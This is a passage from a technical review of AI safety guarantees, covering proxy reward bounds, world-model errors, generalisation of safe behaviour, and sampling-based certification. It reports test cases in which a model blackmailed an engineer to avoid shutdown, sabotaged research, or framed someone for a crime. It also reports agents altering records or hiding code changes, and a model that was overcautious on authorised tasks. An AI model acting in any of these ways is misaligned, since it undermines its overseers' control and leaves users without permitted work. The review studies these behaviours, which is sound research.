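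A second version of the theorem allows some generalisation by dividing the outcomes into known cells, with the same reward throughout each cell and independent rewards in different cells. The formula is unchanged, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound can remain just as high. If the environment is deterministic and all the outcomes in a cell are attainable in exactly the same environments, reaching the cell is as hard as reaching any one outcome in it.

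The conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. For example, a cell might contain a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million. If the outcomes are all attainable in the same environments, the bound stays at 2.3 million bits. If they are attainable independently, the agent can reach at least one of them in 63% of environments, and the bound falls to 3.7 bits.

"The lights stay on all year" describes an enormous number of detailed histories, and an agent that can't produce one of them can usually produce another. For cells this broad, independence seems closer to the truth. But a low bound doesn't prove that a short, safe proxy exists. The lights may stay on in a history where the agent has disabled the protective shutdowns, so the true reward varies within this cell. Cells with a constant true reward would have to be narrower and harder to reach.

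The designer must also finish the proxy before the agent learns about the environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest instead letting the agent ask about outcomes as it goes, so the designer wouldn't have to plan for environments that never arise. Plaut similarly argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that no reward function designed or learned in advance can deal with the uncertainty of new situations.

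### Goldilocks' law

A proxy with very little information can still be useful if the agent optimises it gently. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies. It then shifts probability towards policies with a higher proxy reward, with a KL penalty for departing from the starting distribution. The parameter λ sets the strength of the optimisation.

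Their "Goldilocks' law" states that for any budget of bits, however small, some proxy within the budget and some λ above zero give a higher expected true reward than the contemporary value. The main condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

The proof uses a reward equal to the true reward multiplied by a small number η, plus random noise. As λ rises from zero, the expected true reward initially increases at a rate of η times the variance in true value among the starting policies. If half of those policies are worth 0.4 and half are worth 0.6, the variance is 0.01, so with η = 0.1 the initial gain is 0.001 per unit of λ.

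This gain is an average, so the agent may do worse than before in some environments. Developers also can't use the law to choose λ, because they can't measure the true reward.

### When the agent's world model is wrong

Marklund and colleagues assume the agent knows its environment perfectly. Real agents often plan with a *world model*, an estimate of how the environment responds to their actions, and errors in it can mislead them even if the objective is right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a world model as exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of some pair of policies. This is the definition of reward hacking with a wrong environment in place of a wrong reward, and the main theorem is the same. On any policy set that contains an open set, a model avoids exploitation only if it ranks all policies correctly or, trivially, if all policies tie in the model or in reality.

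The usual proof for reward hacking doesn't carry over, because expected total reward is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. The new proof compares the direction of policy change that most quickly raises the real expected total, J, with the direction that most quickly raises the model's predicted total, Ĵ. If the directions differ anywhere, some small change raises J and lowers Ĵ, so the two rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. If the directions agree throughout a small region, they agree everywhere, because J and Ĵ are both ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the two rankings are then identical.

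For finite policy sets, designers can in principle find an imperfect but unhackable proxy reward. The paper finds no equivalent result for world models and gives a counterexample with three policies. But every possible model ranks those three policies correctly, so no error in the model could mislead the agent. It remains open which finite policy sets allow an imperfect but safe model.

### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

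Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also defines a relaxed guarantee. A model is *ε-exploitable* if it assigns one policy a value more than ε higher than another's when the other policy is really better by more than ε. Whether this can happen depends on how far ahead the agent plans and how accurate its model is.

Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.9 is roughly like planning 10 steps ahead. Let δ be the model's largest error, over all states and actions, in the probability of any set of next states. No policies can produce a reversal greater than ε if the effective horizon is at most

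H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If the developer tolerates reversals of up to 1 and the model's error is 1%, H is (2 + √400)/2, or 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01% raises H to 101 steps. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ).

This guarantee holds uniformly over every environment within δ of the model, but reaching the required accuracy can take a lot of data. For an action that leads to one of 1,000 equally likely states, the typical error falls to 1% after about 1.6 million tries and to 0.01% after about 16 billion. The agent needs this accuracy for every action in every state, including states it rarely visits.

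Within the safe horizon, the model's estimate of any single policy's value is off by at most ε. The guarantee still allows the agent's chosen policy to fall short of the best by up to 2ε, because the model can overestimate the chosen policy by ε and underestimate the best one by ε. With ε = 1 and a horizon of 11, that is up to 2 points out of a possible 11.

The formula is *tight*, meaning that any longer horizon is unsafe for some model with the same error. The proof uses an agent that earns 1 at every step until it enters a state where it earns nothing forever. One action is safe and the other leads to that state with probability δ, but the model swaps the two. With δ = 1%, an agent that takes the wrong action earns 10 instead of 11 at a horizon of 11, and 50.5 instead of 101 at a horizon of 101. With δ = 100%, this is the pair of environments in which a single wrong action ends all future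 reward.

### Traps

Kosoy calls such a state a *trap*. Once the agent enters it, its regret must grow in proportion to time. No agent can therefore guarantee vanishing average regret across the mirrored pair of environments, or across any larger family that contains the pair, as most broad families do.

A nonuniform guarantee is impossible too. If one method eventually succeeded in both environments, the longer of the two times it took would be enough for both, so the guarantee would be uniform over the pair. Only a task-specific guarantee is left, with a different policy for each environment.

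Some standard guarantees hide this problem. In *episodic learning*, the agent either returns to its starting state after each episode or is judged only on how well it does from the state its earlier mistakes left it in. Under the second rule, an agent can fall into a trap and still have low regret. Kosoy notes that algorithms with these guarantees over sufficiently general families eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they never stop exploring at random.

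Kosoy restores vanishing regret by letting the agent delegate any action to an adviser. The adviser must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. It can otherwise be quite incompetent. In an environment without traps, even an adviser that acts at random meets both conditions.

The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses about the environment and the adviser, then repeats these steps:

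1. It picks a hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe under all of them, because the adviser never enters traps. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates the probabilities after each step and discards any hypothesis that has become very unlikely.

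With the two switches, the agent delegates the first press, sees which switch the adviser chooses, and needs no further help.

As the effective horizon h grows, the bound on average regret shrinks like h^(−1/4), while the number of delegations grows like h^(1/4). Extending the horizon 10,000-fold therefore cuts the regret bound to a tenth and requires about ten times as many delegations. The regret bound is uniform over the N hypotheses, but it grows at least as fast as N^1.5. With 100 times as many hypotheses, the bound is at least 1,000 times as large, and offsetting that takes a horizon at least a trillion times as long. The theorem doesn't cover infinite families, or an adviser who enters a trap even one time in a thousand.

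### When asking for help is enough

Vanishing average regret is also a weak standard if some mistakes are fatal, because the average can be low despite rare disasters. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore require the agent's total added risk of catastrophe relative to a human mentor to approach zero. They also require the agent to ask for help less and less often. The agent may assume that an action the mentor considers safe is nearly as safe in very similar situations.

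In the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking a mentor for help falls to zero is provably almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Such an agent can avoid catastrophe if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated on particular cases. The same conditions make ordinary online learning possible, so a mentor removes the additional difficulty that catastrophes create.

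This guarantee is also uniform over a family of objectives. The agent never observes how risky its actions were, so its behaviour doesn't depend on the risk function, and the result holds simultaneously for every risk function that satisfies the similarity assumption.

In their later work, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor in environments with traps and infinitely many states. Kosoy's agent can eventually outperform a mediocre adviser, but the proof requires finitely many states. Plaut and colleagues' regret bound grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the bound on average regret per step takes 16 times as many steps when n = 1, but about 4 million times as many when n = 10.

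### What an agent must know to do well everywhere

All of these positive results rely on a source of information, such as an accurate model or a safe adviser. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent can't do well across enough environments without the information in a *causal model*, which specifies which events tend to occur together and what would happen if someone changed one of them. In their setting, the agent makes one decision and has a fixed objective. Someone alters the environment, for example by setting one variable to a new value. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise in the new environment.

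If the agent's regret is at most δ under every such change and every random mixture of changes, then in almost all environments an approximate causal model can be reconstructed from its decisions alone. The model's error is proportional to δ when δ is small, and the model is exact when δ is zero.

The reconstruction finds the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent predicts whether a pump will fail and earns 1 for a correct answer. With probability q someone will sabotage the pump so that it fails, and otherwise they will switch on a heater beside it. A perfect agent switches its prediction from "works" to "fails" when the overall chance of failure passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, the pump must have a 20% chance of failing with the heater on, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Repeating the test with the heater off shows whether heat affects the chance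 of failure. If the agent's regret can be up to 0.02, it might switch anywhere between a 49% and a 51% chance of failure, and the 20% estimate could be off by about 1.6 percentage points.

The theorem also implies that some training data can never support a uniform guarantee. Records in which heat and pump failures occur together could mean that heat causes failures or that failing pumps give off heat. Cooling the room prevents failures in the first case but not in the second. However many of these records an agent has, it can't predict the effect of cooling correctly in both cases without experiments or further assumptions.

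Doing well under changes to every relevant variable is a very demanding requirement. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have learned less of the causal model. Their proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, although they expect the result to extend to those that do.

### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for an agent that pursues many goals in one environment. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for every goal. Its choices then determine the probability P of each transition in the environment, with an error of at most

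√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The procedure gives the agent either-or goals. For example, the agent might have to choose between getting a machine to start on at most 30 of its next 100 attempts and getting it to start on more than 30. The agent's choice indicates which outcome it has the better chance of achieving, and varying the threshold of 30 narrows down the probability that the machine starts.

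The guarantee requires competence at every goal, but in an experiment by Richens and colleagues, competence on average was enough. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the longest goal length at which the agents' average regret was at most 4%.

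An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action is an exception, because it can be optimal for every goal of this kind even if its policy provides no information about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that observe only part of their environment.

The two theorems show that doing well in many environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in a single environment. Transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal in a single environment, but they may not determine which of two simultaneous events causes the other. An accurate causal model is enough for both tasks. An agent that reliably pursues one objective across all these environments therefore has the information needed to pursue any other objective in them,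 including a harmful one.

Richens and colleagues suggest that developers could extract a capable agent's world model and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. But the model may leave out rare disasters. For an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound for a transition with a probability of one half is about 7.5 percentage points. For a transition with a probability of 1 in 1,000, it is about 0.47 percentage points, almost five times the probability itself. The agent could satisfy the competence requirement without learning that this transition is possible. To bring the error bound down to half the probability, the agent would have to be equally competent at goals with about 8,900 subgoals.

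## Whether safe behaviour carries over to unseen tasks

The theorems about general agents assume an agent that already does well on every goal. But developers train a system on only some tasks, check that it behaves safely on those, and then hand it to customers who give it other tasks. Even perfect evidence about every training task provides only a separate guarantee for each of those tasks, unless safe behaviour carries over to untested ones.

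Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safety is inherently harder to carry over to unseen tasks than competence, so better training methods may not be enough. The reason they give is that the best safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than the best behaviour without safety requirements.

### How sharply behaviour has to change

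Learning from a sample of tasks is easiest when similar tasks call for similar behaviour. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function f measures how badly this can fail. It is the smallest number that

|f(x) − f(y)| / |x − y|

never exceeds, for any two different inputs x and y. In other words, it is the function's steepest slope.

Suppose the best behaviour is a function of the task, with Lipschitz constant L. An agent that copies the best behaviour for the nearest training task, at distance h, is off by at most L · h. If L is 11 times as large, the training tasks have to be 11 times as close together to give the same bound. This takes about 11 times as many tasks if one number describes each task, 121 times if two numbers do, and 26 billion times if ten do. These are worst-case figures for an agent that only copies, and a learner that finds a pattern may need far fewer tasks.

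### Steadying a drone

The theory concerns linear control, and its formulas for one dimension allow a small example. Suppose a drone hovers near a fixed point, and x is its displacement from that point. At each step a tenth of the displacement remains, the drone applies a correction u, and a gust w pushes it:

next x = 0.1x + u + w.

The penalty at each step is qx² + u², where x is the displacement and u is the correction. Each value of the weight q, between 0 and 1, defines a task. A customer who is filming might choose a high q, and one who wants to save the battery might choose a low q. For each q, the best correction is proportional to the displacement, u = −kx, so the agent only has to learn how the *gain* k depends on q.

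The controller that Slutzky and colleagues call unsafe treats the gusts as random and minimizes the expected cost. The safe controller assumes an adversary chooses the gusts, within a limit on their total energy, and minimizes the worst-case cost. Control engineers call this *H∞-robustness*.

For gains up to 0.1, the worst-case cost per unit of gust energy is (q + k²)/(0.9 + k)², which is lowest at k = q/0.9. At q = 0.09, the gain reaches 0.1 and the correction cancels the remaining displacement. A larger gain would overshoot, so k stays at 0.1 for every higher q. The unsafe gain is 0.1p/(1 + p), where p solves p = q + 0.01p/(1 + p).

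| Task weight q | Unsafe gain | Safe gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.033 |
| 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.100 |

The steepest slope is 1.11 for the safe gain and 0.10 for the unsafe gain, a ratio of 11. Correction brings little benefit under the unsafe controller, because 90% of any displacement disappears by itself. The worst adversary pushes the drone in the same direction at every step, so the displacement persists and a stronger correction is worthwhile even at a low q.

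Over the whole range of tasks, however, the safe gain changes only twice as much as the unsafe gain. The ratio of 11 comes entirely from tasks with a low q. A learner that knew the safe gain follows a straight line from zero and then stays flat could recover it from two tasks. So a large Lipschitz constant makes generalisation harder, but not impossible, for a learner that knows nothing else about the function.

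### The theorem

In a system with several dimensions, matrices replace the numbers. A determines how much displacement remains, B the effect of the correction, D the effect of the gusts and R the cost of correcting. The task is a matrix Q. Write ‖A‖ for the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. Slutzky and colleagues prove that

Lip(safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] · Lip(unsafe),

under these conditions:

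- Displacements die out quickly without any control. ‖A‖ must be below 1/(1 + √2 + √2‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖), which is never more than 0.414.
- A, B and D are symmetric, and A, B, D and R all commute. The system then splits into separate one-dimensional problems like the drone's.
- The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how close any one of these problems comes to combining the slowest decay, the strongest control and the cheapest corrections. In at least one problem that attains α, the entries of A and D must not be zero.

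For the drone, α is 1 and the theorem guarantees a ratio of 1/(0.1 × 6), or 1.67, far below the true ratio of 11. If a fifth of the displacement remained at each step, the true ratio would be 6, but the theorem would guarantee only 0.83, which is too low to establish that the safe map is steeper. The guaranteed ratio grows without limit as ‖A‖ shrinks. Slutzky and colleagues also estimated both constants in random systems with four and eight dimensions. The safe map was consistently steeper, even in systems that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

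The theorem compares exact controllers, so more data about each training task doesn't help with unseen tasks. A student could copy the safe teacher perfectly on every training task and still have to guess how the gain changes between those tasks.

### Three experiments

In each experiment, Slutzky and colleagues train one student to imitate a safe teacher and another to imitate an unsafe teacher, which pursues the task and ignores safety. They then compare each student's actions with its teacher's, on training tasks and on unseen ones.

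The first experiment uses ten-dimensional linear systems. In one version, a neural network learns the map from tasks to controllers using 64,000 tasks and is tested on 16,000 others. In the other, it learns from the teacher's actions on 800 tasks and is tested on 200 others. These systems fall outside the theorem's conditions because ‖A‖ is 0.5.

The second uses a simulated quadcopter that has two seconds to fly to a target. The students learn from flights to 30 targets and are tested on 10 others. One safe teacher avoids 25 forbidden cubes. Another trained against an adversary that could push the quadcopter with a force of up to 20% of its weight.

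In the third, a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, learns to create and update customer records in a simulated browser. The teacher, GPT-5.2, receives seven safety rules in the safe version and none in the unsafe one. The rules require it, for example, to notify the user before saving personal data and to give a warning before entering an invalid phone number. There are 24 training tasks and 6 test tasks, each with 9 variations.

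For the first two experiments, the table gives the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's output as a percentage of the teacher's squared output. For the customer records, it gives the percentage of actions that don't match the teacher's exactly.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, learning controllers | Safe | 0.01% | 12.7% |
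| Linear, learning controllers | Unsafe | 0.13% | 0.14% |
| Linear, learning from actions | Safe | 0.02% | 40.2% |
| Linear, learning from actions | Unsafe | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Quadcopter | Safe (cubes) | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| Quadcopter | Safe (pushes) | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |

In every setting, both students did well, or about equally well, on the training tasks, but the safe teacher's student did much worse on unseen ones. The gap was largest in the linear systems, where its error was about 90 to 120 times the other student's. When the researchers raised the number of dimensions to 20, the safe teacher's student also had about four times the other's error on training tasks, so in that case the difficulty wasn't only in generalising.

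### Imitation error is not harm

These numbers measure imitation error, not how often accidents happen. Slutzky and colleagues chose this measure because safety requirements change how much reward is attainable, which would make a comparison of rewards misleading. But a student can differ from its teacher and be just as safe. In a linear system with several dimensions, for example, several controllers can have the same worst-case cost, and the teacher uses only one of them. A small error can also be unsafe in some places, since an error of 1.4% could be harmless in open air but cause a collision beside a forbidden cube.

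The customer-records result is especially hard to interpret because a correct warning in different words counts as an error. The safe teacher took 2,673 actions in its 270 demonstrations, and the unsafe teacher took 2,349, so about 12% of the safe teacher's actions were extra. If the safe teacher's student matched none of these extra actions on unseen tasks, but matched the rest as often as the other student did, its error would be about 27%, close to the observed 25.9%. The warnings could therefore account for the whole gap between the students, and we can't tell from the error rate whether the student omitted or reworded them.

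The students also had to infer what safety required. The quadcopter received its own state and the target but not the positions of the cubes, and a flight to a new target may pass a cube that no training flight came near. The language model never received the seven rules. Developers who can give the system a map or a list of rules have an easier problem. The experiments also cover only imitation, whereas an agent that practises in its environment gets direct evidence about what goes wrong.

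The experiments show that a system's competence on unseen tasks is poor evidence of its safety on them, even when it has learned to be competent and safe equally well on the training tasks. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for ways to represent tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relationship between them.

### From chat to tool use

Developers of large language models face the same problem when they train a model to refuse harmful requests in conversation and customers then use it as an agent that can send payments or change records. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available models on 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version and a version in which the model could call tools. Twenty fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it lacked a required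 authorisation.

The first two columns below are their results. The last follows from those and the overall rate of unsafe calls.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

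Refusals carried over to some extent. Every model was less likely to make an unsafe tool call for requests it had refused in chat. The difference was large for Llama, but for Qwen a refusal in chat was a poor predictor of what the model would do with tools. Command R's low rates of unsafe calls are weak evidence of safety, because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

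The results also depended on the deployment's standing instructions. Replacing neutral instructions with explicit safety instructions reduced the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. A developer's test under one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave under a customer's different instructions.

Larger models have the same problem. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 17,420 runs. Each model sometimes refused a request in its final reply even though it had attempted the forbidden tool call. With explicit safety instructions, the models still produced 219 such cases.

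Agents can also fail by being too cautious. *AgentBoundary* (2026) separately varies whether a task looks risky and whether the agent has permission to do it. GPT-5.5 would score very well on a test that counted only unsafe actions, because it blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions that looked routine, but it completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky.

### Training that did carry over

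The strongest evidence of good transfer comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the model's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. That training had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for agents.

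The researchers compared several kinds of additional training data. The size of the data is given in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The last column is an average over three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
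| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Chats advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice chats, the user faced the dilemma, not the AI system, and there were no tool calls. Training on these chats still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on the chats also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the tests didn't reduce misalignment on separate assessments. So a developer who trains on cases that resemble a test can get a low failure rate on that test without making the system much safer elsewhere.

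The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice chats to fit Anthropic's document on Claude's intended values. Without this rewriting, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about those values and on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Models trained on the same demonstrations can also generalise differently depending on what they learned earlier. In an experiment, Anthropic trained copies of a model on documents that described different values for each copy, then trained them all on identical examples of preferences between cheeses. When asked about new subjects, such as art and transport, each copy favoured the values in its own documents. The advice chats may have worked because a general principle gives the model a simpler map from tasks to safe behaviour,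 as Slutzky and colleagues hoped a better representation would.

These results don't amount to a uniform guarantee. The main tests covered three kinds of harm, and later case studies by Anthropic still found concerning behaviour in simulated deployments, such as agents altering records or hiding a code change. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that training models to refuse in text, without any tool calls, improved decisions about tools in some models but not reliably in all of them. This was a small pilot with one training run for each combination of model and method.

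### Other languages

A customer can also change the deployment by writing in another language. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that safe behaviour learned in widely used languages often deteriorates in languages with little training data. Most of the studies it covers attribute this to uneven language coverage in the original training data.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measures how strongly harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili trigger the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a model's refusals in English. For most combinations of model and language, the signal was less than 10% as strong as in English. The models appeared to represent what the prompts meant without connecting that meaning to refusal.

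A weak internal signal doesn't necessarily mean the model will give a harmful answer, however. Gupta and colleagues measured a similar signal in their tool experiments, and it predicted unsafe calls fairly well. But restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 13% of those calls in one model and 90% in another, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

Developers may be able to repair some of the damage without collecting new safety data in every language. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) transferred parts of a model with English safety training into models specialised in low-resource languages. Without further training, the combined models gave less harmful answers and performed about as well on general tests.

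### After fine-tuning

Customers often *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on their own examples. This produces a new policy, so a guarantee about the original policy doesn't directly apply to it. Researchers have found that bad behaviour learned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can carry over to unrelated subjects, which they call *emergent misalignment*.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The effect appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping earlier. When they fine-tuned models on medical data instead, early stopping kept untruthful answers from spreading in 67% of cases.

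That is encouraging, but a third of those cases remain, and a customer can't tell in advance which group a new model will fall into. Researchers still disagree about why the effect happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that some attribute it to fine-tuning strengthening a harmful persona already in the model, others to the intentions the examples imply, and others to the training process itself. Until one of these explanations can predict which fine-tuning is safe, developers need to test the fine-tuned model itself, including on requirements they kept out of its training.

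## Certifying most requirements by sampling

A developer who holds some requirements out of training needs to know how many to hold out and what it proves if the system meets them all. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua answer both questions with a framework they call *Aligned-PAC learning*. Just as ordinary PAC learning uses a sample of examples to draw conclusions about new examples, Aligned-PAC learning uses a sample of requirements to give an average guarantee that also covers untested requirements.

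### Why each requirement has its own threshold

Each requirement has its own loss ℓ, distribution of cases D and threshold τ, and belongs to a weighted population T. The goal is a policy h with a low value of

P over (ℓ, D, τ) from T [expected loss of h on D > τ].

To see the effect of the thresholds, suppose one driving situation in 1,000 is a hazard. The loss in a hazard is the probability of a collision, and the loss in ordinary driving measures how far the car departs from what human drivers do.

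| Model | Loss in ordinary driving | Loss in hazards | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.1004 |
| B | 0.110 | 0.020 | 0.1099 |

Model A has the lower average loss, although it crashes in half of all hazards. With separate thresholds of 0.12 for ordinary driving and 0.05 for hazards, B meets both requirements and A fails one. The hazard requirement can also have as much weight in the population as the other, no matter how rare hazards are on the road.

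### Measuring the misalignment gap

Suppose a developer has trained a policy on a known list of requirements and wants to know whether the results are too optimistic. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua score each requirement by its *squared violation*, which is zero if the expected loss is within the threshold and otherwise the square of the excess. The *misalignment gap* is the average squared violation over the whole population of requirements minus the average over the training requirements. A large gap means the policy does worse on the population than on the training requirements. A small gap doesn't show that the policy is good, because a policy that violates every requirement by the same amount has a gap of zero.

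The simplest way to estimate the gap is to draw N requirements from the population and N from the training list, test the policy on k fresh examples of each, and subtract one average score from the other. The estimate is within ε of the true gap, with confidence 1 − δ, if

N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε.

For an ε of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. Even then, the result is not very precise, because squaring shrinks violations smaller than 1. A policy that exceeded every threshold by 0.1 would have an average squared violation of only 0.01.

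The estimator needs several examples per requirement because it is biased. For example, if a requirement has a threshold of 1/2 and its loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the expected loss equals the threshold, so the true violation is zero. But a test with one example gives a squared violation of either 0 or 1/4, which averages 1/8. With k examples the average is 1/(8k). Testing more requirements doesn't remove this error, because violations can't be negative, so nothing offsets the overestimates.

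A *multilevel estimator* corrects most of the bias with less sampling. It starts with one example for each of many requirements. It then estimates how the average score would change with two examples per requirement, then four, and so on, using fewer requirements at each level. To estimate a change, it takes a requirement's score on all the examples at that level and subtracts the average of its scores on each half of those examples. In the coin-toss example, this correction is −1/8 if the two losses differ and 0 if they match, so it averages −1/16. Adding it to the initial 1/8 gives 1/16, the average score for two examples.

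The whole and the halves share the same examples, so much of the random error cancels. The bound on the correction's variance falls by a factor of four at each level, while the number of examples per requirement doubles. The total number of examples therefore grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that every method needs at least a constant times 1/ε² examples and at least a constant times 1/ε² fresh requirements. The bound on requirements holds even if the exact score of each one is known, just as an opinion poll needs many respondents even if they all answer truthfully.

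With the constants in the proofs and 95% confidence, however, the multilevel estimator needs fewer examples than the simple one only when ε is below about 0.0015, and at that accuracy both need around 20 billion examples.

### A certificate for passing every test

Certifying a good system is much cheaper than measuring the gap. A developer can fix the policy, draw fresh requirements, test each one on a few fresh examples, and accept the policy only if its average loss is within the threshold on every requirement. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that this supports the claim "at most a share ε of requirements are violated by more than γ", with confidence 1 − δ, if the developer uses

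2 ln(1/δ)/ε requirements, with ln 2/(2γ²) examples of each.

To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of requirements are violated by more than 0.1, the developer needs 600 requirements and 35 examples of each, or 21,000 examples in all.

If the claim is false, the policy has more than a 1% chance of violating a fresh requirement by more than 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, 35 examples reveal such a violation with probability at least 1 − exp(−2 × 35 × 0.1²), or about 50%. The policy therefore has at least a 0.5% chance of failing the test of each requirement, and its probability of passing all 600 tests is below 5%. Each test can be this unreliable because the certificate doesn't identify which requirements the policy violates.

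| Largest share violated | Margin | Requirements | Examples of each | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 600 | 35 | 21,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 5,992 | 35 | 209,720 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 600 | 3,466 | 2,079,600 |

Because the developer fixed the policy before testing, none of these numbers depends on the size of the hypothesis class, and a network with a billion parameters needs no more tests than a filter with one cutoff.

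The theorem limits how often a bad policy passes, but a good one can easily fail. Suppose every requirement allows a failure rate of 10%, and the policy's true rate is 2% on each. If each requirement is tested on 35 examples, four or more failures exceed the threshold, which happens by chance about 0.5% of the time. The policy then has only about a 5% chance of passing all 600 requirements.

Testing each requirement on more examples solves this problem. With 150 examples per requirement, a test detects a violation of more than 0.1 at least 95% of the time, so 316 requirements are enough for the same certificate. The total rises to 47,400 examples, but the policy with a 2% failure rate now passes almost every time.

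The 95% confidence also applies only to a single attempt. A developer who keeps resubmitting one bad policy, with a fresh sample of requirements each time, could have a better than even chance of passing by the 14th attempt.

### How a certified system can still fail

A requirement with less than 1% of the weight can fail completely without contradicting the certificate. Suppose a ban on helping anyone make nerve agents has 0.1% of the weight. There is a 55% chance that none of the 600 draws selects it. Developers should therefore separately test any requirement they consider essential and use sampling for the rest.

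The certificate also allows the policy to violate every requirement by up to the margin. If the threshold is one collision in 1,000 trips, a margin of 0.1 would permit a collision on one trip in ten. The proof works with any test that catches a serious violation at least half the time, so the developer could instead require 693 trips without a collision, which catches any collision rate above 1 in 1,000 at least half the time. If all 600 requirements were this strict, the policy would have to handle 415,800 cases without a failure.

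If the developer corrects the failures that a test reveals, the corrected policy needs a new test with new requirements.

A harder problem is making the population represent what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a cow detector that was trained only on cows in grassy fields and fails on cows on sand. If every requirement involves grass, the detector can receive a perfect certificate. They suggest that an AI agent could generate the requirements, but warn that it may have the same blind spots as the system it is testing. A large number of requirements isn't evidence of good coverage, since many could be near-duplicates.

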